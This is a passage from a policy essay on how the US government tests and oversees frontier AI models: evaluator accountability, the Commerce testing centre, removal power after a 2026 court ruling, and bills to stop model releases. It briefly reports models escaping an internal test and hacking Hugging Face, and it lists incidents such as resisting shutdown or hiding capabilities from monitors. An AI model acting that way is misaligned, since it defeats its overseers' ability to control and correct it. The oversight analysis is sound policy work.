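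Outside review suits all these forms, including a contracted laboratory, which may drift towards its sponsor's priorities, and an industry-funded body, which may drift towards its members'. Biber describes a range of powers for the reviewing agency, from only commenting on a decision to blocking it, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can in effect do when a federal project threatens an endangered species. Blocking powers are more effective but lead to delays and lawsuits, which would be hard to fit into a 30-day testing window.

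Auditors with the right clearances could still be very useful, even if they could only comment, by publishing the share of staff time that went to hacking, biology, loss of control and everything else each year. Congress would then see a loss of biology testers within a year or so. By contrast, the review of NIST came eight years after it published the flawed standard, and the Church Committee began work more than 25 years after the CIA's first covert operations.

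## Who answers for a verdict on a model

If a testing body clears a model and criminals later use it to shut down a chain of hospitals, people will want to know who made the decision and on what evidence. So will a developer that loses a month's sales because the body wrongly flagged its model.

Evaluators can answer to the president, Congress, the courts and the public. The president can fire most senior officials. Congress can question them, cut their budgets or change the law they work under. A court can cancel an unlawful decision, but only if somebody sues. The public can vote a government out if it learns what the government did. Strengthening one kind of accountability can weaken another, because an official whom the president can fire at any moment has a strong reason not to tell Congress anything that embarrasses the White House.

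### How a coordinator and an agency compare

The president can easily hold a coordinating body accountable, because he can redirect or close it by memorandum. Everyone else has a harder time, because the body divides each verdict among several offices. In the 30-day example, the NSA, CISA and perhaps a White House official each supplied part of the verdict, so each could blame the others if it was wrong. Alexander Hamilton warned in 1788 that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", a line Chief Justice John Roberts quotes in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

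A president could fix much of this cheaply by having one named official sign each verdict, with every agency's findings attached. That official should be someone Congress can question. White House advisers often decline to testify, as Tom Ridge did, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the records of staff who only advise the president.

The Senate confirms the head of a large agency, and congressional committees can call the head to testify. The agency's orders also have legal force, so American courts are more likely to review them than to review advice. But Congress may blame the head for a decision that someone else made. The head may be following instructions from the White House, or may have come to trust the companies that supply most of the agency's information.

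| | President | Congress | Courts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating body | Can change or close it by memorandum | Several committees each see a part | Little to review if it only advises | Sees little unless the office publishes |
| Large agency | Can fire its head but not abolish it | Confirms the head and sets the budget | Can review its rules and orders | Knows who is in charge, but not always who decided |
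| Contracted laboratory | Acts through the sponsoring department | Questions the sponsor | Review the government's decision, not the laboratory's advice | Depends on what the sponsor releases |
| Industry-funded body | Acts through the supervising regulator | Questions the regulator | Usually hear a case after the regulator has | Depends on the body's own rules |

### The Commerce centre since April

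It has become hard to tell in practice who answers for CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, although on paper the department's Senate-confirmed secretary clearly does.

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, within days. Around the same time, according to a senior Commerce official cited by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director.

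In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. According to ABC News, members of Congress were asking by August why the reports had stopped. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one company preferred a stronger examiner to an unpredictable one.

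According to a 12 October report, three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official who blamed poor coordination with Commerce wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

The Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November describes a looser arrangement, in which officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force instead.

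Critics fear that political staff could now change or tone down findings on cyber attacks or biological weapons to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The order of events counts against a simple version of the first view. The White House removed a director in April and publication stopped in June, while the centre still formally answered only to Commerce, so it had little independence left to lose by October. Supporting the second view requires an example of the centre's findings changing a decision, and none is public. In June, Fall joined the technical meetings only after Anthropic's models had gone offline.

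Since Cairncross left in November, Clayton has been acting cyber director as well as intelligence director. If the three officials still report to the cyber director, they now report to Clayton, who also oversees the NSA. That would put the government's main civilian and intelligence testers under one person, who could settle disagreements between them before anyone else heard about them.

Informal reporting is a problem whichever view is right. If someone softened one of the centre's findings, Lutnick could tell Congress that the White House had handled it, and the White House could say that the centre belongs to Commerce. Even people who dislike the move might prefer a formal transfer by published order, because it would at least show who was in charge.

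### Could a new agency be independent?

For most of the past century, Congress thought it could pass laws to stop the president from firing the head of an agency without cause. It relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that Franklin Roosevelt could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without a legal cause. Congress gave members of many later commissions the same protection.

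In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his priorities and alleged no neglect or misconduct, although the statute required such a cause for removal. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Trump 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who uses that power must answer to the president. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and the Court considered all three powers executive. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, answered that nothing shows the framers adopted a general rule letting presidents remove officials at will, and that Congress had cared greatly about independence when it created such agencies.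 Roberts replied that protecting an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress.

An AI agency that could order a model off the market would almost certainly fall under the same rule. If Congress protected its director from being fired anyway, the courts would probably strike out that protection and leave the agency running under a director the president could fire at any time, as the Supreme Court did with the CFPB in 2020.

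The ruling has limits. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let the Federal Reserve keep its protection because of the long tradition of independent monetary policy. An AI agency would have no comparable tradition to cite. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) says the Fed may be a unique exception. According to another firm, Jones Day (2026), some justices thought the decision left important questions about how much executive power the Fed may use. The Court also declined to rule on the judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court.

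A third limit matters more for model testing. The Court noted that some offices have no executive power at all, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress do its own work. Writing tests, running them and judging the results look much more like investigation than enforcement. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of a testing body that reported to Congress and could not give orders.

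The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her early. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A testing office set up the same way could tell Congress that an AI model was dangerous even if the president disagreed, but stopping the release would still be up to someone the president could fire.

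A new agency could probably have power over releases or independence from the president, but not both. Even without power over releases, its independence would be uncertain, because the Court did not define where executive power begins. An office that could demand a developer's weights would be easier to challenge than one that tested models companies volunteered.

Congress can still require any agency to meet deadlines, give written reasons and publish its results, whoever runs it. It can also ask a president to explain a firing, but that is a weak protection. The law requires a president to give 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen of them without notice. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not give them their jobs back.

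Roberts defends presidential control by arguing that when officials use power badly under it, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." That argument is weak for AI testing in 2026, because voters can't blame a president for ignoring a warning they never heard about. The benchmark is classified, the voluntary framework is unpublished and the centre's reports no longer appear. The administration has also not said how it will check whether companies keep the safety promises they made in September.

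### Three ways to stop a release

The June order against Anthropic relied on export-control law, and the Cato Institute criticised the order for lacking a reasoned and transparent process. Three later proposals would create a power designed for AI models, and they differ mainly on whether officials or a judge would act first.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would be in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the department would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent danger involving more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological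 weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had checked the model. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

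The word "imminent" could cause trouble before a release. If a laboratory found on day 20 that an unreleased model could help someone make a virus, Anthropic's lawyers could argue that nothing was imminent because no customer had the model yet. A judge might well reject that argument, but Commerce would need the ruling before the 30 days ran out.

The draft would also bar every other federal official from suspending a model, and stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has good reason to want this, since it would prevent a repeat of June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security and escaped models are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism,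 Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the head of CISA, order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not pause the order. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

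This power would come too late to stop most releases, because the Secretary could use it only after an incident outside testing. Even a terrible score on a biology test would not be enough. Qualifying incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding a capability from its monitors, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

According to The Next Web, the sponsors cited two events as reasons for the bill, but the bill fits neither very well because it exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing". The first was the June jailbreak of Fable 5, after which the sponsors thought Commerce had used export law "awkwardly". Researchers found that jailbreak by testing the model, so it would probably not count as an incident. The second was OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. Lawyers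 could dispute whether the exemption still applies once a model has broken out of a test and attacked a real company.

The SAFE AI Act would also let officials act first, but they could do so before anyone was hurt. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties and due process for companies. The Commerce Secretary would hold that authority. The sponsors released an outline on 19 November and were still taking advice on the text, so the terms of any appeal could change.

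| | Who could stop a model | What would justify it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | A judge decides before any order |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened outside testing | Reconsideration by the Secretary; petition to an appeals court within 60 days |
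| SAFE AI Act outline, November | The Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger | Due process promised; text still to come |

At the error rates given earlier, if either of two testers could flag a model, nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms, so review matters. If officials shut down every flagged model and developers had to wait months for an appeals court, safe models would be off the market all that time, at enormous cost. But if a judge had to approve every order first, a dangerous model could stay on sale while the lawyers prepared their cases.

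An emergency order that lapsed after ten days unless a judge renewed it would reduce both risks. None of the three proposals clearly provides for this. The FRONTIER Act comes closer because its orders are time-limited, and the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) adds that companies could challenge the orders in court and that Congress would receive every one. The Kill Switch Act also requires a report to Congress after each order, but sets no deadline for the report.

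### One committee for a divided verdict

Different congressional committees oversee the agencies that test AI models. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, the science committees oversee NIST, and others oversee CISA and the weapons laboratories. If a coordinator combined these agencies' findings badly, perhaps no committee would see enough of the evidence to notice. This problem is familiar from Homeland Security, which many committees oversee.

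Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee on AI, a committee Congress sets up for one subject. House Democrats were preparing a similar one before the November elections, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu led the effort, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. The plan depended on Democrats winning the House, which they did. They take control in January 2027.

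The House committee would have subpoena power, so it could question the NSA, the Commerce centre and the White House about the same model in the same week. But select committees often can't write laws or set budgets, and this one would add to the overlap between committees unless the existing ones gave up some jurisdiction. The White House could also fight a subpoena for longer than a frontier model stays current. The committee would be most useful for investigating a decision afterwards, as the Church Committee did with the CIA. That inquiry led to permanent intelligence committees with cleared staff.

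### Checking a finding that is secret

Members of Congress can read classified reports, but few could tell whether a hacking benchmark was any good. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that Congress needs its own technical experts and suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it from 1972 until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. The idea has had support from both parties. With cleared staff and a secure computer, such an office could rerun a sample of the NSA's tests and report the results to the intelligence committees. It would also be a good candidate for a head the president can't fire, since it would only investigate and inform.

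Courts have some experience with secret evidence, which a judge can read without showing it to the company. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the government had to give Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell wind farms near a Navy site, and a chance to respond. When TikTok challenged the law that could ban it, the government submitted classified material, but the courts upheld the law in 2024 and 2025 without relying on that material. A developer could therefore probably insist on seeing the unclassified reasons for an order, which is more than Anthropic received in June. It would have much more trouble challenging a failed test whose questions were secret.

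Some problems will become known only if an insider reports them. Asterisk points out that an engineer who sees a model do something dangerous in testing may have no protected way to report it if no law has been broken. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect such reports. A worker who complained of retaliation could go to federal court if the Labor Department had not ruled within 180 days, so an unfriendly administration could delay a case but not keep it out of court.

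Government testers could go to prison for telling a newspaper about classified findings. A tester who thought a superior had softened a report could instead complain to an inspector general with the right clearances, who could compare the tester's original findings with what reached the White House and Congress.

The public can't see classified results, but the government could report every six months how many models the testers examined, how many they flagged, and how often officials overruled the testers. It could do this without revealing any test questions.
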